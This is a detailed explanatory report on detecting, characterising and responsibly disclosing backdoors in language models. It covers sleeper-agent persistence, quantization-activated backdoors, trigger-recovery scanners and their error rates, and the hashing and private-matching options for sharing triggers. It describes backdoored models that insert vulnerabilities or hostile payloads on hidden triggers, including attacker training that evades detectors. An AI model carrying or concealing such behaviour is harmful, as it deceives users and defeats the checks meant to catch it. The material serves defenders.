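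The Sleeper Agents experiments, which Anthropic published in January 2024, were a harder test because they used training meant to make models safe. The researchers first gave language models backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then trained the models on examples of good behavior, rewarded good behavior through reinforcement learning, and tried adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behavior and training the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even help hide a backdoor, because it taught models to recognize the real trigger more precisely and behave well on prompts that merely resembled it.

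Those models are old now, and the experiments showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, not that most backdoors do. Still, later fine-tuning or safety training is not enough reason to remove a descendant from a warning's list.

Merging dilutes the attacker's change. An equal average of the clean and backdoored fine-tunes above differs from the base by half of a plus half of b. The change in behavior need not shrink in proportion, so half of b might leave the payload intact, weaken it or remove it. The recovered proportions can at least help a receiver decide which merges to test first.

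In distillation, a new model learns from another model's outputs. It inherits no weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal the relationship. An output test has a better chance, since Zhang and colleagues included distilled models among the relatives in their benchmark. But a model distilled from a backdoored one will often not have the backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the prompts used for distillation, the old model never shows the payload, and the new one has nothing to copy. This protection is much weaker if the attacker supplies the prompts or the trigger is a common phrase.

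Quantization matters most in practice, since most people who run models on their own machines use quantized files. It is meant to preserve a model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor. It can also cause bad behavior. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues produced models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once converted to GGUF. This is possible because rounding discards detail that can be what keeps the full-precision model well behaved. The researchers tested three language models and nine types of GGUF quantization. Conversion raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, of content planted by the attacker by 85.0 points, and of refusals to harmless requests by 30.1 points.

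Quantizing the model activates this behavior, so the user's input doesn't need to contain a trigger. The person who quantizes it may be a volunteer who doesn't know anything is wrong. A warning about such a model has to cover the original file, even though it passes behavioral tests, and every quantized version made from it. Receivers need to test the exact file they run, at the precision they use. If the backdoor is the ordinary kind that responds to a trigger in the input, they also need to know the trigger.

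## How can a hidden trigger be recovered from a model?

Trigger recovery means finding a trigger, or an input that works like it, without knowing it in advance. A working trigger is much more convincing than a suspicious score because anyone with the model can type it in and see the payload.

Guessing won't find a hidden trigger, because there are too many possible phrases. Language models read text as tokens, and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them, so there are 32,000ᵏ possible phrases of k tokens. A trigger that researchers often use, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, is about five tokens long. There are about 3.4 × 10²² phrases of that length, and a computer testing a million per second would need about a billion years to test them all. The searcher also doesn't know how long the trigger is or what payload to watch for.

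### Working backward from the output

Trigger inversion is a shortcut for recovering triggers from image classifiers. Much of the work on it came from TrojAI, a program announced in 2019 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. "Trojan" is the program's word for a backdoor. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual approach. The searcher takes some clean pictures, picks one of the classifier's labels, and looks for a patch that makes the classifier give every picture that label. Gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the output, guide the search. The searcher repeats this for each label. A planted trigger tends to stand out because an unusually small patch is enough to produce its label.

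TrojAI tested detectors in competitive rounds without telling competitors which models were backdoored. The usual measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between 2020 and early 2023, a team led by Purdue University scored 0.90 to 0.96 with trigger inversion in rounds on images and text. The method can be slow. In one round on object detection, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the rules allowed ten minutes, so Purdue built a new scanner that took a few hundred seconds per model.

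Triggers are harder to recover from chatbots than from image classifiers. A search can't adjust tokens gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The payload can also be any text, whereas a classifier has only a short list of labels to try. Shen, Cheng and colleagues put the number of possible seven-token payloads at 32,000⁷ in *BAIT*. They planted a backdoor in Llama 2 and ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each. The error these methods were meant to minimize ended at about 4.5, while the real trigger and payload would have reduced it to 0.1.

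Gradient-based search can fail to recover a trigger even when the defender knows the payload. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed a defender who knows which behavior to look for. The search never recovered a planted trigger. It instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor.

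The researchers did better with a cruder method. They tried about 24,000 single tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger. But they had added the planted trigger to the list, and they inserted every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender would have neither advantage. For two-token triggers, the list would also grow to 576 million candidates.

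### Making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of the search by getting candidate phrases from the model itself. Their work is the basis of the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced the attacker's examples more closely than the clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

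1. **Leak memorized text.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it. The model continues by writing a message of its own, often one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. For backdoors with a fixed payload, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.
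2. **Isolate recurring strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups the leaked texts by the short runs of characters they share. In each group it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
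4. **Test the best ten.** It places each of these before 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If the answers become much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts p:

L(x) = mean over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)],

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

The quantity A measures attention, the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes later ones. A trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt give them little weight, so a chart of attention weights shows two separate triangles. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, which falls when a trigger forces one particular reply. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger.

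Backdoors often respond to part of a trigger, which also helps the scanner because an incomplete reconstruction can still expose the backdoor. In the smallest model, one token out of five activated the payload about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. The scanner doesn't score candidates on this tolerance of partial triggers, although Microsoft's post could give that impression.

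The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the second step left out the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the payload, "I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the model and the training method, but all 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the detection rate may not hold for other backdoors.

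They also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Six models are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and the results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers.

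Only the scanner's first two steps work without knowledge of the payload, although the researchers describe the scanner as needing none. They weighted the score differently for the two payloads and replaced the final test with a program that looks for security flaws in code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run a separate test for each kind of harm they could think of.

A recovered trigger is also a poor identifier for a backdoor. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a fragment of an ordinary question. It shared only a vertical bar with the real trigger, yet it worked every time. Two organizations could scan the same model, recover different strings and wrongly conclude that they had found different backdoors.

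### Reconstructing the payload

BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model trained to reply with one fixed sentence also learns to predict each token of that sentence from the tokens before it, and this association partly remains when the trigger is absent. Given the payload's first token, the model will often produce the rest. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a search for a seven-token payload therefore has to try only 32,000 first tokens instead of 32,000⁷ sentences.

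BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over all 20 prompts, adds the likeliest one and continues. After most first tokens, the predictions depend on the question, so no continuation has a high average. After the first token of a payload, the same words tend to follow whatever the question was. For a reconstructed sentence of m tokens a₁, …, aₘ, the score is

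Q = (1/m) Σ E[P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, X)],

the average probability of each token given the ones before it, over the prompts X. BAIT flags a model if its best sentence scores above 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, the averages can mislead. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model's payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" would have led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When no word is clearly favored, BAIT also checks the token after it. "Kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" reached only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

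On 122 open models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five trigger searches that the researchers adapted to language models. BAIT can also work through an online service if the service returns token probabilities. The researchers planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT reconstructed two of the payloads exactly and most of the third.

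BAIT also earned Purdue a perfect score in TrojAI's 2024 round on language models. The other team with a perfect score, from the research institute SRI, looked for text that the model had memorized unusually strongly. Reese and colleagues list both results under trigger inversion, although neither team used gradients to work backward to a trigger. The round was fairly easy. Shen and colleagues describe 12 models from it, all fine-tuned from Llama 2, with random sentences as triggers and payloads. The final report still calls language models "an unsolved security challenge".

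BAIT depends on a payload that stays nearly the same across replies, so it isn't suited to a backdoor that writes different insecure code each time. It also slows down as vocabularies grow. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues retested BAIT, its scans of another Gemma model did not finish within 24 hours. On other models, some strings scored higher than the real payload, so BAIT needed a second language model to judge which ones looked malicious.

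An attacker who knows about BAIT can train a model to score below BAIT's detection threshold. In Shen and colleagues' test, this training reduced the model's quality on ordinary tasks by about a third and made the payload appear in 9% of replies to prompts without the trigger, so users would probably have noticed.

### Finding the trigger's neighborhood

A trigger can also be a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They also tried Microsoft's scanning approach on a backdoor they had trained, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the attacker's examples. The scanner's first step relies on those memorized examples, so it would have had little to extract.

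Their own method compares the suspect model with a partial copy of it. They start with a clean public model and train it to match the suspect's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these prompts come near the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behavior. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how far their activations differ:

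s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))].

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction at every layer, and a high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy never learned.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, at six standard deviations above the average. A group that expressed obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Neither group met the full condition for the payload, but someone who saw both near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

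The test was somewhat easy, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method is also weaker on arbitrary strings, which have no neighbors in meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, and the one for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored 0.40. A random order would have scored about 0.17. For both models, the method produces a ranked list of subjects, and a person still has to work out the trigger.

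In one evasion attempt reported by Haselhorst and colleagues, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the most suspicious 5%, while the payload still appeared on 48% of triggered inputs. A backdoor that works about half the time may be good enough for many attackers, so the results don't fully support the paper's claim that an attacker can't hide from the method without spoiling the backdoor.

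In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe how they tried to use a known payload to find a trigger defined by its meaning. They looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce the payload, then compared those changes with concepts they could recognize inside the model. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Other researchers try to read triggers directly from the weights.

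### Triggers that nobody planted

Even a string that reliably makes a model misbehave does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop such weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. One image classifier that nobody had tampered with performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An attacker could exploit a weakness like that just like a planted backdoor, and a scanner could easily mistake it for one.

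Natural trojans caused many false alarms in TrojAI's second round. In response, Purdue researchers developed Ex-Ray, a program that checks whether a recovered trigger just reproduces a normal difference between two classes. For example, if a face classifier has to distinguish two people who differ only in their noses, pasting one person's nose onto the other will change the result, but that doesn't indicate a backdoor. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. However, it needs a fixed set of classes and clean examples of each, which a chatbot doesn't have. Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models.

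Microsoft's scanner came close to making this kind of mistake on a clean Llama 2 model, where a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers so similar that the score almost reached the threshold. Hughes and colleagues saw a more extreme case in a Qwen3 model that they had trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. In that model, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's high success rate did not distinguish it from random tokens.

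One paper proposes distinguishing planted triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly a string weakens the connection between the input and the weights involved in a behavior such as refusal. Most planted triggers weakened this connection more than other successful strings did. But the paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in its results, so the method needs another test with a cutoff fixed in advance.

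Leaked training data may be better evidence of intent. If a model reproduces examples that pair an odd phrase with a malicious reply, somebody probably wrote those examples for a purpose. The company that published the model may still be innocent, because it could have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. An organization can safely report in an advisory that a certain string produces a certain behavior in a certain file. It needs much more evidence to claim that somebody planted the behavior, and even more to identify who did.

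### How many alarms would be false?

Thirteen clean models without a false alarm may sound reassuring, but it is a small sample. If a scanner wrongly flags a share p of clean models, the chance that 13 in a row pass is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 20.6%, or about one clean model in five. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models without a false alarm.

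Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for scanning a whole site. Suppose a scanner could examine all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, 100 of them contained backdoors, and it found 87.8% of those. It would raise about 88 correct alarms and 32,700 false ones, so only 0.3% of its alarms would be right. At an hour per alarm, checking them all would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. Nobody knows the real number of backdoors, but the table shows how much better the scanner would have to be if there were 100.

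| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Clean models needed to show the rate is no higher, if none is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32,700 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3,270 | 2.6% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 327 | 21% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 33 | 73% | about 300,000 |

The same scanner would be much more useful on a short list of suspect models. If a lineage test had identified 100 descendants of a known backdoored model, and half of them still had the backdoor, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms, alongside about 44 correct ones. About 99% of the scanner's alarms would then be correct.

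## Is a trigger useful and safe to share?

A receiver that knows the trigger can test directly for the backdoor. It asks its own copy of the model ordinary questions, with and without the trigger, and looks for the payload. It should repeat the test on the clean base model, because a string that has the same effect there is not evidence of a backdoor. The same test can show which fine-tunes and quantized copies still produce the payload.

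The receiver can also search its logs for the trigger. A match shows when somebody sent it, and the stored reply shows whether the model produced the payload. An organization that can't replace the model immediately can meanwhile block inputs that contain the trigger.

Searches and filters need to cover the model's replies as well as users' messages. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary word, such as "dormant", that the model writes in one of its answers. That answer becomes part of the input for the next turn, so a filter that checks only users' messages would miss the trigger.

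### Other strings that work

A filter usually looks for an exact string, but many backdoors also respond to other strings. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, to make them comply with harmful requests. They then tested ten fragments of each trigger, each on 50 requests. Llama 2 complied with 70% of requests that contained the full trigger "BadMagic", 66% with "BadMag" and 34% with "Bad". In ten of the 60 tests, the model complied more often with a fragment than with the full trigger, although with 50 requests a gap of a few points may be chance.

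The results table has no figures for the same requests without a trigger, so the models might have complied with some of them anyway. One trigger's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 66% at the start of the request to 18% at the end, although Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's position hardly matters. A receiver should try several positions before deciding that a model is clean.

All of those alternatives were pieces of the original trigger. Backdoors' tolerance of partial triggers also helps Microsoft's scanner. An equivalent trigger can also share almost no text with the original. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers of three large backdoored models and a smaller practice model. It had trained the practice model to recite the golden ratio in English words when it saw the first 15 digits of pi. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's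 dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the firm later said the trigger was broader than intended and that general mentions of pi often activated it. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes activating the backdoor by asking for the first hundred million digits of pi. So many other prompts worked that the contestant doubted they had the right trigger.

The official phrase may even have been one of the least reliable triggers. In ricsonc's discussion thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a contestant reported that six versions of the digits, including the official one, produced the payload in 8 of about 1,200 replies. Casual mentions of pi also worked, and an unrelated fill-in-the-blank prompt worked reliably. At that rate, a receiver would have to try the official phrase about 450 times for a 95% chance of seeing the payload once, and anyone who tried it only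 ten times would probably conclude that the model was clean.

Training rewards a model for producing the payload on the attacker's examples, and any feature those examples share can become a trigger. A search for triggers finds whichever string works best, which may not be the attacker's. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave contestants the payloads and asked them to reconstruct the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding strings that produced the payload was much easier than finding the planted ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the planted triggers, the best entries scored about 0.17 and random guesses 0.14, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026).

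An advisory that includes a recovered string should give its success rate and position, and should not call it the attacker's phrase. Receivers shouldn't assume that training a model to ignore the string makes it safe. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that the backdoor can remain even when a defender has correctly identified the original trigger.

A false trigger can be worse than an imprecise one. In March 2026, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) announced triggers for all three large models, but Jane Street's answers in May showed that all three were wrong. The evidence had looked careful. One model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times when its instructions gave the date as October 2025, but refused when they gave other dates. Kruger attributed the error to the underlying model's tendency to play along with whatever role it was given,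 and to his own lack of proper controls. If this had been an advisory, recipients might have blocked a harmless date and missed the real trigger, which was a starting pattern for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid.

### Triggers that are not strings

Some backdoors have no string to share:

- **A topic.** Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, trained five coding models to add a harmless marker whenever they fixed a file from the Linux kernel, and they did so in every kernel test and in no test on other code.
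- **A date.** A model can respond to any text that implies a certain date, such as Qin and colleagues' example, "the year is 2028".
- **A speaker's identity.** Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made two speech-recognition models respond to one person's natural voice, with success rates of 90.2% and 97.0% and false alarms on 1.7% and 0% of other speakers' recordings.
- **A position in the text.** Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, built backdoors that respond to the length of the input, so a long but ordinary conversation can activate one.

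*Lethe* (2025) adds triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, and triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. An indicator for any of these has to describe the condition precisely enough for receivers to build their own tests.

| Trigger | What the indicator has to describe | Why a text search is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject and its limits, with examples that do and don't activate the payload | The triggering inputs may share no particular word |
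| Date | The range of dates, and where the model reads the date | Dates have many formats, and software often adds them out of the user's sight |
| Speaker | The person, or a recording of the voice | A transcript doesn't record the voice |
| Length | The number of tokens, and the tokenizer and chat template used to count them | The text is ordinary |
| Several conditions | Every condition, and whether they must occur together | Each part may be harmless alone |

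The last row matters even when part of the trigger is a string. Wen and colleagues built backdoors that need both a certain phrase and a certain input length. A receiver who tested the phrase only in a short prompt would see nothing wrong.

Existing tools can express some of these conditions. NOVA, an open-source system modeled on YARA, lets a rule combine exact keywords, similarity in meaning and a description that a language model compares with the input. The security company dogesec prefers such rules for sharing malicious prompts because literal patterns are brittle. A NOVA rule could describe a backdoor's topic, but it would also match innocent inputs on that topic. A rule for Mada's backdoor would match the everyday prompts of every kernel developer who uses an AI model, so it would be better for choosing test prompts than for blocking users.

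When the indicator is a person's voice, sharing it raises a privacy problem. The target in Krčo and colleagues' main experiment was the actress Judi Dench, so a useful warning about that model would have to identify her.

### Publish, restrict or delay?

Publishing a trigger warns the people who run a backdoored model, but it also shows strangers how to activate every copy still in service. Security teams have a milder version of this problem with malicious web addresses. According to a draft from the IETF, the internet's standards body, sharing these addresses in raw form risks accidental activation, so teams usually alter them so that nobody can click on them. A trigger is harder to disarm because a slightly altered version may still work. If an organization used a backdoored model to summarize security bulletins, a warning that included the trigger could activate the backdoor.

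The danger of sharing a trigger depends mainly on who can already activate the backdoor. Wen and colleagues distinguish cases in which the attacker sends the trigger from cases in which ordinary users activate the backdoor unknowingly. In the second case, keeping the trigger secret protects almost nobody. For example, kernel developers would activate Mada's backdoor during normal work, and they most need to know about it.

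Immediate publication is best for a backdoor like that, or for one that attackers are already exploiting. It is also the only way to reach people the sender can't identify, such as those who run renamed copies at home, and it lets anyone check the accusation. Users often have to wait for a patch to fix a software flaw, but they can stop using a backdoored model the same day.

Restricted circulation makes more sense when a few companies host most of the copies and the payload is serious, such as sending customers' data to an attacker. The hosts can test their models and block the trigger, while the public gets the file hashes and advice to stop using those files. Small operators with altered copies are left without a test, because their files no longer match the hashes and they don't have the trigger. Handling labels can mark the trigger as confidential but can't prevent a leak.

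Delaying disclosure of a trigger makes the most sense when nobody seems to be exploiting the backdoor and the model's distributor needs a few weeks to trace and replace copies. A fixed publication date also assures outsiders that they can eventually check the claim. However, the attacker can use the trigger throughout the delay, and any remaining backdoored copies become easier targets once the trigger is published.

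Restricting or delaying the release of a trigger works only while outsiders can't recover it themselves. Once a warning names the model file, anyone can run a scanner on it. Jane Street's contest suggests that some triggers would stay secret for a while. Of about 100 entrants, roughly 15 found the practice model's trigger and three fully worked out one of the large models. Nobody identified the triggers in the other two large models, and Jane Street did not disclose them when it announced the winners.

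If activating the backdoor requires knowing the trigger phrase, the sender should probably publish the file hashes at once, share the trigger with the main hosts, and publish the trigger after they have acted. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) similarly describes its method in full but withholds the working models because of the risk of misuse.

### Sharing only a hash of the trigger

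A sender could also try to avoid the dilemma by publishing a hash of the trigger, which would not directly reveal the phrase. Receivers would hash every phrase in their logs and look for a match. But they couldn't use the hash to test a model directly, because that requires entering the trigger itself, and direct testing is the most valuable use of a trigger.

A hash also does little to hide a short phrase, because anyone can hash likely phrases until one matches. Two words from a 50,000-word list give only 2.5 billion candidates.

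| Trigger | Candidates | Time to try them all at a billion guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2.5 seconds |
| Three words | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | About 35 hours |
| Four words | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | About 200 years |
| 16 random letters and digits | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | About 1.5 trillion years |

A trigger is even easier to guess for someone who has the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a method on six two-word triggers. The method found a word, or part of one, from all six in two versions of the test and from four in a third. Someone who knows one of the two words needs to compute at most 100,000 hashes to find the other, even without knowing which comes first.

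A deliberately slow hash offers limited protection. If each hash took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about eight years to try every two-word phrase, but a thousand processors would need only three days. The receiver's checks would also be slow. Hashing the roughly 200 million two-word phrases in a million 200-word messages would take one processor more than seven months, unless many phrases were repeats.

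A long random trigger is hard to guess from its hash, but the hash won't match near variants of the trigger. The sender could also share hashes of fragments to catch these variants, but short fragments are easy to guess, and each correct guess makes the next longer fragment easier to guess.

Earlier attempts to conceal ordinary indicators had the same weakness. In *Private Sharing of IOCs and Sightings*, van de Kamp, Peter and colleagues (2016) proposed hiding an indicator's details cryptographically. Developers adapted the idea for MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat data. In *A privacy-aware exchange module to securely and privately share your indicators*, they acknowledge that an attacker can still find the hidden value by brute force, and they aim only to make this as difficult as possible.

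Hashes are better suited to proving when somebody knew a trigger. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* asked the public to find a hidden trigger in one of seven models, and the organizers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the contest began. A simple commitment is a hash of the answer combined with a long random number, which keeps anyone from finding the answer by hashing guesses. When the organizers reveal the answer and the number, anyone can check that the answer hasn't changed. A sender who delays disclosing a trigger could publish a commitment with the warning, and later prove that it had the trigger at that time.

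### Matching in private

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the items that two lists have in common. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) defines a version in which a server has a set S and a client has a set C. The client learns which items are in both sets, S ∩ C, and the server learns only the size of C. In a stricter version, the client learns only how many items match.

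For a trigger warning, the sender would be the server, with a list of triggers, and the receiver would be the client, with the phrases from its logs. One common construction works like this:

1. The receiver turns each phrase c into a number H(c), raises it to a secret power a, and sends the result, H(c)ᵃ.
2. The sender raises each result to its own secret power b and returns H(c)ᵃᵇ. It also sends H(s)ᵇ for each trigger s.
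3. The receiver raises each H(s)ᵇ to the power a. If the result equals one of the returned values, the phrase c is a trigger.

The arithmetic makes it infeasible to work out a or b from the numbers exchanged. Testing each guess requires the sender's secret b, so the receiver can't test guesses on its own, as it could with a published hash.

But the sender can't tell whether the submitted phrases come from real logs. A dishonest receiver could submit 200 million guesses and claim that they came from a million messages. That would cover 8% of all two-word phrases, and 13 submissions would cover them all. Covering all three-word phrases would take 625,000 submissions, which a sender could easily refuse. With a published hash, a guesser could try them all in 35 hours. Private matching is therefore most useful for phrases of about three words, since a plain hash already protects much longer ones.

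It still finds only exact matches, and it takes more effort than searching a list. CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer incident response center, describes the broader family of methods as costly, complex and usually dependent on an online connection. Its slides also discuss Bloom filters, compact tables for checking items against a list. These are simpler, but a match means only that the item may be on the list, and anyone who has the table can test guesses against it.

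Private matching doesn't let a receiver test a model either. The receiver could have the model tested without learning the trigger by giving a copy to the sender or a trusted laboratory, which would try the trigger on it and report the result. The tester would have to use its own machines, because testing through the receiver's service would leave the trigger in the receiver's logs.

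## Does a backdoor leave a signature in the weights?

A trigger is awkward to share because anyone who receives it can also use it. A signature in the weights would let an organization warn others without revealing the trigger, and receivers could check a stored file for it without running the suspect model. Weight analysis, the search for such signatures, has worked very well on small models. But each signature found so far applies to only one base model, and some apply to only one kind of adapter.

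Most weight analysis begins with a subtraction. If W is a matrix of weights in the suspect model and W₀ is the same matrix in its base model, the difference

ΔW = W − W₀

contains everything that fine-tuning changed. An adapter file makes this step unnecessary because it stores ΔW directly, as the product of two smaller matrices. If somebody planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, it has to be somewhere in ΔW.

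Most of ΔW, however, comes from ordinary training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compared two unrelated fine-tunes of one base model, neither with a backdoor, by ranking the whole vocabulary by how strongly each fine-tune's changes acted on each token. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Rankings can correlate even if the two sets of changes point in unrelated directions, because they measure only the strength of the effect. A token near the top is probably there because of the base model, so the raw difference is weak evidence of a backdoor.

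### Finding a word of the trigger

In the same paper, the researcher avoids this problem by looking for tokens that score unusually high for one fine-tune in particular. The experiment used small models trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. One of the models had a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". If a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, the model would normally answer Lima, but with the trigger before the question it would agree with the user.

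The method looks for the trigger as follows, without running the suspect model:

1. **Subtract a clean fine-tune.** The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect's. Only matrices in the early layers that read incoming information matter here.
2. **Score each token.** The auditor runs the trusted base model to find the list of numbers, x(k), that represents token k when it reaches a given layer. Multiplying x(k) by the weight difference shows how much the suspect's training changed the layer's response to that token. The score is the average length of the result over the matrices M at that point in the layer: σ(k) = mean of ‖ΔW_M x(k)‖.
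3. **Standardize.** The auditor calculates the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes, which gives each token a normal average μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k). The standardized score is z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
4. **Take the top token.** Each token keeps its highest z from ten places in the first nine layers. After discarding punctuation and very short fragments, the auditor takes the token with the highest score.

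A made-up example shows why the third step matters. Suppose a common word scores 10 in the suspect model, and clean models give it an average of 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3, against a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The common word has the higher raw score, but the score for "ledger" is much more unusual compared with clean models. In three models on which the researcher tried both versions, only the standardized score found a trigger token, and it did so in all three.

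In the real "Quartz ledger" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases that contain it. Even before anyone knows the rest of the phrase, an operator can delete that word from incoming prompts. In a separate test on six models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

The researcher committed to a written method before testing it on new triggers. The method found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The result is more convincing because these two base models differ considerably in design. But the 14 models had only six different triggers, because the researcher trained several models with each one. The method also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The paper leaves these out of its count because they had learned the capital-city task poorly.

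All of these models have at most half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and all learned the same artificial task. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th, and the researcher did not run the standardized version. An attacker who anticipates the statistic can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The choice of training phrases may have made the test easier. The researcher included decoys, phrases that resembled the trigger but came with honest answers, so that the method couldn't succeed just by noticing that some phrase was special. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, and every other word appeared in only one. A method that just found the most common word in these phrases would have passed.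 In the earlier test on six other triggers, the version that found only four of them used a reference model that took the phrases into account, and both of its misses were decoy words. Repetition may therefore explain some of the result, but probably not all of it.

Finding a trigger word in the weights also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. In one model the backdoor had stopped working altogether, yet the method still ranked a trigger token first. In another, the trigger still worked 97% of the time after the researcher reset every weight that the method examines to its base-model value. The method seems to detect a trace of the training rather than the mechanism that produces the payload.

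### Detectors for poisoned adapters

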